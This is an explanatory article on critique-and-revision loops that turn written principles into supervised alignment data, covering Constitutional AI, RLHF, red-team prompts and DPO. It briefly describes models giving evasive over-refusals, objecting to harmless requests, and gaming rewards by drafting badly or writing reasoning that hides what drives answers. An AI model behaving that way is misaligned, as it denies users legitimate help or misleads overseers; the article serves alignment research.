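# Critique-and-revision loops for generating supervised alignment data

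## The idea and the background it needs

A critique-and-revision loop is a method for turning written rules into training data for a language model. The model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer against one of the rules, and rewrites the answer based on the criticism. A developer repeats this for thousands of prompts, then trains a model on the prompts and rewritten answers so that it gives answers of that kind on the first attempt.

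A developer who has written rules for how a model should behave can steer an instruction-following model by putting the rules in every prompt, but this works only while the rules stay there. To get the same behaviour without them, the developer has to train the model on thousands of answers that obey the rules, many of them responses to requests that invite a bad answer. People can write such answers, or read and label what models write, but both are slow and expensive. A critique-and-revision loop has the model write the answers using rules that people supply.

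A *principle* is one written instruction on what the model should look for in an answer and how to change it. A *constitution* is the full set of principles, or a longer document describing how a model should behave and why; some developers call theirs a model spec. The *draft* is the model's first answer. A *critiqued revision* is a rewrite that follows a written critique, and a *direct revision* is a rewrite made from the draft and the principle without a critique.

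*Beyond Preferences* (2026) builds a bare version of the loop from three prompt templates. The first prompts a model for its best safe answer. The second supplies that answer and a principle, and prompts for a rationale and a short list of required changes. The third prompts for a rewrite that uses only the critique. The researchers then fine-tuned a Mistral model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers. All the criticising happens before training, so users of the finished model see only its answer. The same steps can also run while a user waits. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to draft, criticise and revise within a single output, following whatever constitution the developer supplies at that moment.

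### Learning from human answers and human comparisons

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that learning to predict web pages well does not by itself teach a model to follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

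Their first remedy was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on prompts paired with good answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the training adjusts the model to raise $\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, the log-probability of producing that answer. This quantity contains no information about why the answer is good or which other answers would be worse, so the model learns to imitate whatever the dataset contains, including its faults. OpenAI, where the team worked, hired 40 contractors to write and label data, and the SFT dataset held about 13,000 training prompts. A critique-and-revision loop replaces the contractors' answers with revised model answers.

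Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements instead. Labellers compare several model answers to the same prompt. A second model, the *preference model*, is trained on those comparisons to score answers, giving higher scores to those that people would tend to prefer. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues applied SFT and then RLHF to GPT-3, and labellers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to the original about 85% of the time.

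Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the same approach. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hired through online platforms chat with a model and choose between two answers at every turn. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The data was still noisy. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

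Two kinds of score come out of such comparisons, and much of the evidence about the loop uses one or the other. When a preference model gives two answers scores that differ by $\Delta$, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Elo scores, which come from chess, rank whole models. Crowdworkers talk to two models at once and pick an answer at each turn, and the researchers fit a number to each model so that a lead of $D$ points corresponds to a win rate of

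$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 200-point lead about 76%. Preference-model scores differ from Elo scores only by a constant factor. One unit of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate. Only differences between scores are meaningful on either scale, because the zero point is arbitrary.

Preference-model scores deserve more suspicion than Elo scores because no person reads the answers being scored. In their April 2022 work, Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were well calibrated on helpfulness and slightly under-confident on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, but less accurate when both answers in a pair scored high. The models also overrated polished answers. On a question about how American presidential elections work, they scored a fluent explanation with the wrong number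 of electors well above an honest admission of ignorance. A rewritten answer could presumably also score higher just for being more polished.

### Helpful-only models, red-team prompts and evasion

Crowdworkers collected the harmlessness comparisons by trying to get the model to be abusive or to help with something like a bank robbery. At each turn, they chose the *more* harmful of two answers to make the conversation more harmful. A prompt written to elicit harmful answers is called a *red-team prompt*. Anthropic released 38,961 of these attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and they became a main source of prompts for the loop.

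Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Bai and colleagues reported that a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, although training on both kinds of data together largely fixed this. RLHF on the helpfulness comparisons alone produces a *helpful-only model*, which follows instructions well but is far easier to lead into giving harmful responses.

The model trained with RLHF on both kinds of comparison had a different fault. It often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving empty refusals for the rest of the conversation. Such *evasive answers* avoid the subject without explaining the objection. Anthropic returned to the problem in December 2022, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) traced it to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.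 The design of the attack task may also have contributed, because a dataset in which people keep picking the worse answer contains many examples of bad behaviour but few of a bad request handled well.

An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" therefore aims for a model that still declines unethical requests but engages with the person and says why. The aim is partly helpfulness and partly transparency, since a canned refusal doesn't explain what the model objected to. The researchers also hoped to scale up automated red teaming, in which models write the attacks, and to train intensively for harmlessness. If evasion counted as success, they expected such training to produce an assistant that just refuses to help.

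This preference affects how to read the paper's Elo scores. The authors told the crowdworkers who compared models to favour the less evasive answer when two answers were equally harmless. The earlier tests had no such instruction, and the authors suspect that adding it narrowed the measured harmlessness gap between their helpful-only model and the model trained on both kinds of comparison. The harmlessness scores in the two 2022 papers therefore can't be compared directly.

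### The two stages of Constitutional AI

The loop first appeared as a named stage in Constitutional AI, a training method that aimed to make a helpful-only model harmless without any human labels for harm. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, an overview for general readers, lists several problems with such labels: people had to read disturbing material, they could not keep up as answers grew longer and more complex, and the cost shut out many researchers. Bai and colleagues add that nobody can read tens of thousands of preference labels and say what a model would learn from them as a whole. A short list of principles can be read by anyone, and a developer who changes the objective can edit it without collecting new labels.

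The first stage of Constitutional AI is supervised. A helpful-only model drafts answers to red-team prompts, and most of the drafts are harmful. The same model then criticises each draft against a principle and rewrites it, repeating both steps several times. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful. The resulting model is called SL-CAI.

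A critique-and-revision loop asks a model to correct its own harmful answer, which relies on the model being able to recognise harm that it doesn't avoid by default. A helpful-only model will give harmful advice when asked, and will just as readily look for the harm in that advice when asked. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" first tested whether models could recognise harm, using 438 pairs of answers in which one was more helpful, honest or harmless than the other. Language models that reasoned step by step before choosing came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that models somewhat larger than 52 billion parameters, the size of the paper's largest model, would match them. This is encouraging for the loop but doesn't quite test it, because picking the better of two finished answers is easier than identifying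 a fault and writing something better.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. SL-CAI writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. A preference model learns from these choices and from human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning against its scores then turns SL-CAI into the final model, RL-CAI. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback because it is RLHF in which a model, rather than people, judges harm.

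Bai and colleagues run the supervised stage before reinforcement learning to get the model "on-distribution". This stage easily and flexibly shifts the kind of answer the model tends to give. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces. If a model complies with nearly every harmful request, its samples seldom include a thoughtful refusal, and training must run for a long time before there are many to reward. Researchers call this the exploration problem. Fine-tuning on revisions makes thoughtful refusals common from the start, so reinforcement learning needs less exploration and fewer steps.

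The paper suggests another possible benefit. SL-CAI generates the answer pairs used to train the preference model, and reinforcement learning also starts from SL-CAI. Early in reinforcement learning, the preference model therefore scores answers similar to those it was trained on.

These are sensible engineering reasons, but the paper's main training curves do not test them directly. The RL-CAI runs start from SL-CAI, while the RLHF runs in the same plots start from a pretrained model. The RLHF runs that learn harmlessness learn it from human labels. Any difference between the curves therefore mixes the effect of the starting point with the effect of the feedback.

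The method still needs human work. People compared answers for helpfulness to produce the helpful-only model, wrote many of the red-team prompts, and wrote the worked examples that show the model what a critique and a revision look like. The method removes only the need for people to label answers as harmful.

### Three ways to get answers from principles

Revising a draft is one of several ways to produce example answers that fit a constitution, and which way to use is still an open question. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct synthetic training data, including responses in line with its values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes work behind the company's recent safety training in which rewriting answers to fit the constitution had a large effect.

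Filtering is the simplest option. The developer samples answers from the current model, has a judge (usually another model) check each one against the principles, and trains on those that pass. Answers are *on-policy* when they come from the model being trained, which means it already produces them. Filtering can only select from the sampled answers, so it cannot improve a mediocre one, and if good answers are rare, the developer must sample many to find a few. Kutasov and colleagues used filtering to build one dataset of about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge had confirmed that the model turned down an opportunity to misbehave.

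In *principle-conditioned generation*, the developer instead puts the principles into the prompt, samples an answer, and deletes the principles before training, so that the model learns to behave as though they were still there. This requires only one answer per example and can draw out reasoning that the model would not produce unprompted. However, the model has to apply the principles as it writes, without a finished draft to check against them. Kutasov and colleagues did this by adding short passages to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One passage told the model to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans.

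Revision starts from a draft answer, so the model can apply a principle to particular sentences, keep what works and change the rest. A developer who saves the drafts can see what each principle changed. Revision requires at least one more generation per example, or two with a written critique. Like answers produced by prompting with principles, revised answers are also *off-policy*, meaning that the model would not have written them from the user's request alone. This is intentional, but it means training the model to imitate text somewhat different from what it usually writes.

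Developers can combine the three. In Kutasov and colleagues' most effective chat dataset, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. They generated each first answer with a values passage in the system prompt, then gave Claude the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and had it rewrite the answer. Their list of steps includes a review and a rewrite but no separate written critique, so the procedure is closer to direct revision than to the 2022 loop.

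## How one draft becomes a training example

The supervised stage of Constitutional AI takes a request and pairs it with a better answer to form a training example. Bai and colleagues illustrate the steps with a user's request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

The helpful-only model complies with the request, and its draft recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (the advice is fictitious) for logging in to the neighbour's network. The researchers then append a fixed prompt to the conversation, the *critique request*, which instructs the model to look for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in its last response. The model writes in its critique that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, they add the *revision request*, an instruction to rewrite the response without any such content. The model answers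 that hacking the wifi is "an invasion of their privacy, and I strongly advise against it", and warns of legal trouble.

In the last step, the researchers put the revision directly after the user's original question and drop the draft, the critique, and the requests for a critique and a revision. In the resulting training example, a user asks about hacking a neighbour's wifi and the assistant declines and explains why, as if this were its first attempt.

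Since the training example leaves out the draft, the revision has to make sense without it. A revision that opened with an apology for recommending VeryEasyHack would be a reasonable correction, but training on it would teach the model to apologise for things it never said. To prevent this, the revision template in *Beyond Preferences* includes an instruction not to refer to the initial answer.

In this phase, an existing model critiques and revises responses when prompted. The new model is trained only on the finished revisions, so its training data doesn't show how to write a critique. Anthropic's overview for general readers loosely describes this phase as one in which the model "is trained to critique and revise its own responses".

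### The procedure as an algorithm

Let $x$ be a red-team prompt. It is often a partial conversation ending with the user's latest message, so it can contain earlier answers from the assistant, and the loop rewrites only the answer that comes next. Let $p_H$ be the helpful-only model's distribution over text, and let $F$ be a fixed set of worked examples that precede the critique and revision steps. In the 2022 constitution, a principle is a pair $(q, r)$ made of a critique request and a matching revision request. The procedure for one prompt is:

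1. Sample a draft $y_0 \sim p_H(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. For each round $k = 1, 2, 3, 4$:
   - pick a principle $(q_k, r_k)$ at random from the constitution;
   - sample a critique $c_k \sim p_H(\cdot \mid F, x, y_{k-1}, q_k)$;
   - sample a revision $y_k \sim p_H(\cdot \mid F, x, y_{k-1}, q_k, c_k, r_k)$.
3. Store $x$ with its revisions, and discard the draft, the principles and the critiques.

The loop can repeat because a prompt followed by a revision has the same format as a prompt followed by a draft. Each round therefore starts from a clean conversation, and $y_k$ depends on earlier rounds only through $y_{k-1}$. The model has no record of its earlier critiques, so a later round can undo an earlier one. This happens in a sample printed by Bai and colleagues, where a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. In response to the third critique, the third revision puts more emphasis on theft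 being illegal. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the fourth revision removes it.

Training then uses the SFT loss on the stored pairs. If $D$ is the set of pairs and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

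The loss conditions each token of the revision only on the prompt and the revision tokens before it. The principle, the draft and the critique influenced which revision $y$ ended up in the dataset $D$, but they do not appear in the loss. *IterAlign* (2024), a variant in which the model revises against newly proposed principles, uses the same kind of token-by-token log-likelihood.

It helps to write down what the trained model is imitating. Suppose the constitution has 16 principles, as it did in 2022, and each is equally likely. The probability that the loop produces a particular first revision $y_1$ is then

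$$P(y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} \sum_{y_0} \sum_{c} \; p_H(y_0 \mid x)\; p_H(c \mid F, x, y_0, q_j)\; p_H(y_1 \mid F, x, y_0, q_j, c, r_j).$$

The sums run over every possible draft and every possible critique. Fine-tuning pushes $p_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$ towards this distribution, so the new model learns to generate in one pass the kind of response that took the old model three passes.

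Nobody can calculate that sum, because there are too many possible drafts. SFT doesn't need it, since the loss uses only samples from the distribution, and each run of the loop produces one. Some other training methods need the probability itself, which makes the sum a problem for them.

### Critiques where revisions should be

Bai and colleagues found that the helpful-only model sometimes mixed up its point of view and wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or a revision when asked for a critique. They don't diagnose the cause, but the task makes the mistake easy because the model has to write as the assistant, then criticise "the assistant" in the third person, and then write as the assistant again, all within a single stretch of text.

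Such a mix-up can spoil the training example, because the procedure stores whatever text follows the revision request. In the wifi case, the dataset could have paired a question about hacking with a paragraph on why the assistant's last response was harmful. A model trained on many of these examples would start answering questions with critiques of responses that don't exist.

The researchers fixed the problem with few-shot prompting, putting several worked examples before the real task so that the model continues the pattern. The five examples in $F$ share the same format: a conversation, a critique request, a critique, a revision request and a revision. Four deal with harm. In one of these, the assistant has been giving tips to a user who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money. The example then gives a critique objecting to the tips and a revision in which the assistant withdraws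 its help.

In two of the other examples, the draft is already fine. A user who wants to set fire to his boss's car gets sensible advice against it, and one who complains about poor people on welfare gets a thoughtful reply. Both critiques approve of the draft, and both revisions repeat it word for word. These examples teach the model that it may leave a good answer alone, which is probably worth teaching because many of the critique requests assume the draft has a flaw.

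The fifth example, which the researchers included for variety, concerns honesty. The draft confidently explains the physics of Mercury's orbit but includes an irrelevant theorem. The critique assesses how sure the assistant should have been of each claim, and the revision removes the theorem and softens the less certain claims. The revision request in this case includes an instruction to change nothing if the confidence was already right.

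The examples are not polished. In the arson example, the critique reads that arson "should be condoned", which must be a slip for "condemned". The examples mainly show the model where each kind of text goes, so a wrong word does little harm.

Later versions of the loop need similar support. In Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, a guide to running the method on open models, the developers report that they had to use a good system prompt, few-shot examples or post-processing of the answers. NVIDIA's script for building the dataset takes a file of few-shot examples as input, along with the red-team prompts, the critique and revision instructions and a helpfulness dataset.

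Another solution, used in *Beyond Preferences*, is to replace the long shared conversation with separate templates. The critic must return structured data with fixed fields, which is clearly not a reply to a user. The reviser sees that critique but not the principle, so if the critic overlooks a violation, the reviser has no instruction to help it notice. The 2022 revision request, by contrast, repeats what to remove, so a revision can improve on the draft even after a bad critique.

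Kutasov and colleagues also separate the roles by giving the rewrite to a new instance of Claude, which edits the draft without having to treat it as something it has just said.

### What went into the 2022 dataset

Bai and colleagues collected 42,496 red-team prompts written by people. They obtained another 140,335 by showing a pretrained model a few such prompts and having it write more, for a total of 182,831. The response to each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision.

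They combined the revisions with examples of ordinary assistance. For each of 135,296 requests for help written by crowdworkers, they sampled two answers from the helpful-only model and used them without critique or revision. The table gives the resulting mix, calculated from those figures, for training on all four revisions and for training on only the last one.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Examples with all four revisions | Examples with the last revision only |
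|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team, written by people | 42,496 | 169,984 (17%) | 42,496 (9%) |
| Red-team, written by a model | 140,335 | 561,340 (56%) | 140,335 (31%) |
| Helpfulness, written by people | 135,296 | 270,592 (27%) | 270,592 (60%) |
| Total | 318,127 | 1,001,916 | 453,423 |

With all revisions included, the dataset has about a million examples. Nearly three quarters of them respond to an attack, and more than half respond to an attack that a model wrote. Answers to helpfulness prompts are probably longer than revisions, in which case their share of the tokens, and so of the loss, is larger than their share of the examples.

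The researchers sampled everything at temperature 1. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw scores for each possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities. A value of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. Sampling at 1 gives varied drafts and revisions, but some of them are odd.

Training made one pass through the data (one epoch), with 1,024 sequences in each batch and a constant learning rate of half the pretraining rate. If every example occupies one sequence, a million examples produce about 980 model updates. Generating the data took more work than training on it. Each red-team prompt required nine samples (one draft, four critiques and four revisions), or about 1.6 million samples in total for the harmlessness data.

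The dataset includes helpfulness samples to keep the model useful and to show it when an objection is unwarranted. Without them, every example would show an assistant responding to someone trying to provoke it. A model could then reduce its loss by learning to object to everything, since no example would penalise it for lecturing a user who wants a recipe.

The 270,592 helpful answers matter all the more because the model being trained is a pretrained one that has never learned to act as an assistant. Bai and colleagues state this in the method section of the 2022 paper, where they say they fine-tune a *pretrained* model (their italics), although the abstract's phrase "the original model" sounds like the helpful-only model that wrote the drafts. SL-CAI therefore learns to be helpful entirely by copying those answers, and to handle attacks entirely by copying revisions.

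The paper gives no reason for starting from a pretrained model, but at least two are plausible. Further training of the helpful-only model would have to overcome its tendency to comply with harmful requests, whereas for a pretrained model the revisions are the first training in how an assistant responds to an attack. Starting from a pretrained model also makes the comparison between methods fairer, since the RLHF models in the same paper start from pretrained models too.

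The drawback is that SL-CAI learns helpfulness indirectly. The helpful-only model learned it through reinforcement learning on human comparisons, but SL-CAI is trained on only two of that model's responses per prompt.

*Beyond Preferences* follows the 2022 pattern by using an instruction-tuned Mistral model to write the data and training a pretrained one on it. However, its supervised dataset contains only 2,000 red-team prompts with their revised answers, and no separate helpfulness samples. That was enough to compare two constitutions under the same training, but it is a risky way to train an assistant that people will use.

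### Final revisions or all of them

Bai and colleagues contradict themselves about which revisions they train on. They write in the introduction that they fine-tune on "the final revised responses", but in the method section they write that they use the revisions from all of the steps. The second description is more likely to be accurate, because it comes from the detailed account of the method and agrees with another experiment in the paper, in which they train a model called SL-CAI-$n$ on revisions up to and including the $n$-th.

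Training on all revisions makes attacks 73% of the examples, compared with 40% when only final revisions are used, as the table above shows. A replicator who follows the introduction and keeps the same helpfulness data will therefore produce a model with a different balance between caution and helpfulness, even if every revision is identical. This also complicates comparisons within the SL-CAI-$n$ series. If the helpfulness data stayed fixed, attacks made up 40% of the examples for SL-CAI-1 and 73% for SL-CAI-4, so any difference between the two models could come from the proportions as well as from the value of later rounds.

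Including all revisions also affects what the model learns about each prompt, because it trains on four answers to the same request in its single epoch. These answers are often close paraphrases. In the grocery example, the first two revisions both call stealing unethical, advise against it and recommend food banks in nearly the same words, so training on both is almost the same as training on one of them twice. Where the revisions differ, the model learns a mixture of answers, including some that stress the law, some that are gentler, and some early ones that are still slightly harmful.

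Training on final revisions gives one answer per prompt, the one edited the most, but it also gives the last principle a great deal of influence. In the grocery example, the final revision leaves out any mention of the law to suit young children, although nothing suggests that the user was a child. The stored answer would have been different if the principles had been applied in another order. Keeping all four revisions averages over these effects of order.

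Several later projects chose final revisions. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), a replication with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, pairs each initial question with its final revised response. *IterAlign* does the same, and the choice makes more sense there than it would in the 2022 method. Its model checks the answer against each newly proposed principle in random order, revising where necessary, so only the final answer has been checked against all of them. In the 2022 loop, a fourth revision has been checked against at most four of the 16 principles.

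### Training on reasoning and critiques

The models of 2022 answered straight away. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer who revises an answer must also decide what to do with the reasoning that led to the draft. If $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ the answer, the loss on one example has two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(z \mid x) \; - \; \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

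Attaching a revised answer to the original reasoning would be a mistake. In the wifi case, it would teach the model to plan the break-in and then decline to help.

The simplest solution is to leave hidden reasoning out of the data. Kutasov and colleagues turned extended thinking off in their chat datasets, so $z$ is empty and any reasons appear in the answer the user reads.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains on both the reasoning and the answer. Its data comes from principle-conditioned generation, but its treatment of reasoning would carry over to revision. A Claude model writes questions to which some rule in a constitution applies. An open reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, then answers them with the constitution in its instructions and a prompt to consider it while reasoning. The researchers keep only reasoning and answers that are consistent with the constitution. They then remove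 the constitution from the instructions and fine-tune on the remaining examples, mixed with mathematics and coding problems.

Filtering the reasoning is worthwhile because bad reasoning can lead to an acceptable answer, and filtering only the answers would leave that reasoning in the training data. During the later reinforcement learning stage, the same researchers follow recommended practice and leave the reasoning unsupervised. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads may teach it to write reasoning that looks good but no longer reveals what drives its answers.

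A developer can also keep the text that the 2022 procedure discards. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* trains on the entire record of the loop. The model in training writes a draft with 8 to 15 principles in its prompt. A larger model, GPT-4.1, then considers which principles the draft could serve better and decides whether to keep or revise it, and if it chooses to revise, it writes a critique and a new answer. The researchers join all these pieces into one tagged text $o$ and discard some of the cases in which GPT-4.1 kept the draft, so that two thirds of the examples contain a revision. With $C$ as the set of principles, the loss on one example is

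$$-\log p_\theta(o \mid C, x), \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad -\log p_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

for the 2022 loop. The principles stay in the prompt, and the draft and critique become part of what the model must reproduce. SL-CAI, by contrast, learns only the loop's results for one constitution.

Supervised training on these records was useful by itself. On principles that the training had not covered, a judge (Claude Opus 4.8) preferred the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tulu model in 78% of comparisons with the original model, which had the same principles in its prompt. Further training with reinforcement learning raised this to 95%. However, GPT-4.1 wrote most of the text in the supervised examples, so part of the initial gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

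*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* also compares its method with Constitutional AI, using a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for both. The judge preferred the Reflect-Reasoning model about 77% of the time, whether or not the Constitutional AI model had the principles in its prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the test principles were new to both models, and Reflect-Reasoning, unlike Constitutional AI, trains models to adapt to new principles. The two models also went through different reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on critiques.

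Keeping the critique makes the output longer. Averaged across models and test sets, a Reflect-Reasoning model writes 1,424 tokens per prompt, against 238 for the original model with the principles in its prompt. Keeping the critique also creates a problem when reinforcement learning rewards a model for improving on its own draft, because the model can earn the reward by drafting badly. The researchers prevent this by also comparing each new draft with an answer from the untrained model and penalising drafts that lose the comparison. The 2022 loop doesn't have this problem because the model in training never writes a draft.

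### Using the draft as the rejected answer

The loop produces two answers to the same prompt, a draft and a supposedly better revision. SFT uses only the revision, but the draft is also useful as an example of what the model should stop doing. Hugging Face's guide keeps both, with the draft as the rejected response and the revision as the chosen one. In one of its examples, a user wants to steal an iPhone. The draft starts with advice on choosing a target, while the revision explains that stealing is unethical and illegal. After SFT, the developer can train the model further on these pairs.

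A common method for this is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate preference model. With the revision as $y^+$, the draft as $y^-$ and a frozen copy of the starting model as $p_{\text{ref}}$, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

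where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls when the revision becomes more likely *relative to* the draft. No person or judge has to compare the two answers, because the loop itself supplies the label. The label is only as good as the revision, and Hugging Face's developers show a case in which the self-critique missed a violation of the principles.

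*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea most directly. The critiques came from human annotators, who read long answers that a Llama model had written from source documents, highlighted the passages they disliked and marked why. The same model then rewrote each answer in steps, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. The researchers obtained 1,303 steps from 277 answers. They fine-tuned the model on this material in several ways and had people compare the results.

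| Training data | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Final rewrites only, by SFT | 1377 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by a person | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit, as a pair | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite, as a pair | 1612 |
| Every step paired with the next | 1634 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the final rewrites produced no measurable improvement. When the researchers trained that model further on the same rewrites paired with the original drafts, it gained 235 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 79% of comparisons. Both stages used the same rewrites, so the extra information came from the drafts.

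The experiment suggests that a developer with few revisions and an already good model should keep the drafts. It doesn't show that SFT on revisions fails in general. CH-Wang and colleagues had 277 examples, while Bai and colleagues had several hundred thousand. The Llama model that CH-Wang and colleagues trained was also already a competent assistant learning from its own edited text, and a pretrained model has far more to gain from imitation. The human scores come from only 263 comparisons over 40 prompts, and most have an uncertainty of more than 100 points, although an automatic judge with many more comparisons produced much the same ranking.

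CH-Wang and colleagues call principled training on revisions an open question for several reasons. Preference methods assume that a person compared two answers and chose one, but with revisions, nobody has made that comparison or estimated how much better the new version is. An intermediate step may even be worse than the original, for example because half of the answer is in a new style and half in the old one.

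When a small edit leaves two answers sharing most of their words, DPO can reduce its loss by making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. This is called likelihood displacement, and it can leave a model producing text that resembles neither answer. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO training on their stepwise pairs degenerated catastrophically. Of the several alternative losses they tried, one designed for pairs that differ only slightly worked best.

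CH-Wang and colleagues rule out training directly on revisions with reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. These methods compare an answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the process that generated it. Nobody can calculate the second probability for a revision, because it depends on the sum over drafts and critiques described earlier.

For the 2022 loop, the safest pair is probably the draft and a late revision. The two wifi answers have little in common, and one is obviously better. Consecutive revisions of the grocery answer differ by a few words, and it isn't clear that each improves on the one before. Leaving out the intermediate pairs would lose little, since adding them in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues brought 22 points, too few to be statistically significant.

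## Which principles are applied, and how they are chosen

Bai and colleagues wrote the 16 principles for the 2022 loop themselves, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and suggest that a larger set of stakeholders redevelop such principles in future. All 16 concern harmlessness, and many are nearly identical. By a rough count, eight cover harm in general, two cover prejudice and insults, two cover advice that could help someone commit a crime, and one each covers misogyny, controversial statements, suitability for children and tone. The revision request about children reads, "Please rewrite the assistant response to make it more age-appropriate for children." The one about tone calls for an answer like that of "a thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist".

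Some of the critique requests are open questions about whether the answer contains a problem. Four others instruct the model to look for the strongest argument against the answer, so it will almost certainly find something to criticise.

In each round the loop draws a principle at random, regardless of the prompt and the earlier draws. If all 16 are equally likely, the children's principle has a $1-(15/16)^4$, or 23%, chance of coming up at least once in four rounds, and about a third of prompts get the same principle more than once. Eight of the 16 are broad near-copies of each other, so only $(1/2)^4$ of prompts, or 6%, go through all four rounds without a general check for harm.

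### The size of the constitution

Bai and colleagues tested whether a larger constitution produces less harmful revisions. They ran the loop with different numbers of principles and scored the revisions with a preference model trained on human harmlessness comparisons. The number of principles had no significant effect on the scores.

This result is not very surprising, because adding a paraphrase of an existing principle gives the model no new information. A narrow principle, such as the one on misogyny, can improve only the few answers with that fault, so it hardly changes the average score. The test also scored revisions rather than models trained on them. It provides good evidence that a developer doesn't need a long list to remove obvious harm, but little evidence about whether the content of the list matters.

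The researchers still preferred more principles because they thought these made the revisions more diverse. It is unclear how firmly they established this, because they describe the gain in diversity as a finding in the caption to their graph, but say in the main text that they expect it and did not study it quantitatively.

A little information theory shows when the gain should be large. For a given prompt, let $J$ be the principle drawn and $Y$ the revision. The entropy $H(Y)$, which measures in bits how unpredictable the revision is, splits into two parts:

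$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid J) + I(J;Y), \qquad I(J;Y) \le \log_2 16 = 4 \text{ bits}.$$

The term $H(Y \mid J)$ is the variety that remains when the principle is fixed, and sampling at temperature 1 already produces plenty of it. The term $I(J;Y)$ measures how much the revision tells us about which principle was used. It is zero if every principle leads to the same kind of rewrite, however many principles there are. A few principles that lead to different kinds of rewrite could therefore add more variety than sixteen near-copies, which would add almost none.

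Diversity matters for the later reinforcement learning stage, which learns from differences between answers. If training compares each sampled answer's score with the average for its prompt, a model that always gives much the same refusal will get nearly equal scores and learn almost nothing from that prompt. The preference model has the same problem because it learns from pairs of answers written by SL-CAI, and a choice between two near-identical refusals is mostly noise.

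Bai and colleagues saw answers become repetitive during reinforcement learning. Models trained for too long added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to red-team prompts. That stage uses a separate list of 16 principles for choosing between answers. Rewriting some of them to discourage preachy or accusatory answers seemed to help, as did drawing a random principle for each comparison instead of using one throughout. The researchers report both improvements as impressions, without measurements.

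### When the principle does not fit the prompt

Random sampling takes no extra work, but it often pairs a prompt with a principle that has little to do with it. Suppose a draft explains how to build a bomb and the loop draws the principle on misogyny. The revision request then asks for a response that "does not have any trace of misogyny or gender bias", which a model could satisfy literally while leaving the bomb instructions in place. Because the 2022 dataset includes every revision, that answer would become a training example. This seems to have been rare, since the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. A model can also apply a poorly matched principle too strictly, as when the children's principle distorted the last rewrite of the grocery-store answer.

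One alternative is to choose the text that suits the prompt. For each answer, Kutasov and colleagues gave the revising model the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. A whole section can include reasons and exceptions that a one-line principle leaves out, but a person or a model has to decide which section is relevant, and if they choose the wrong one, the revising model doesn't get the right guidance.

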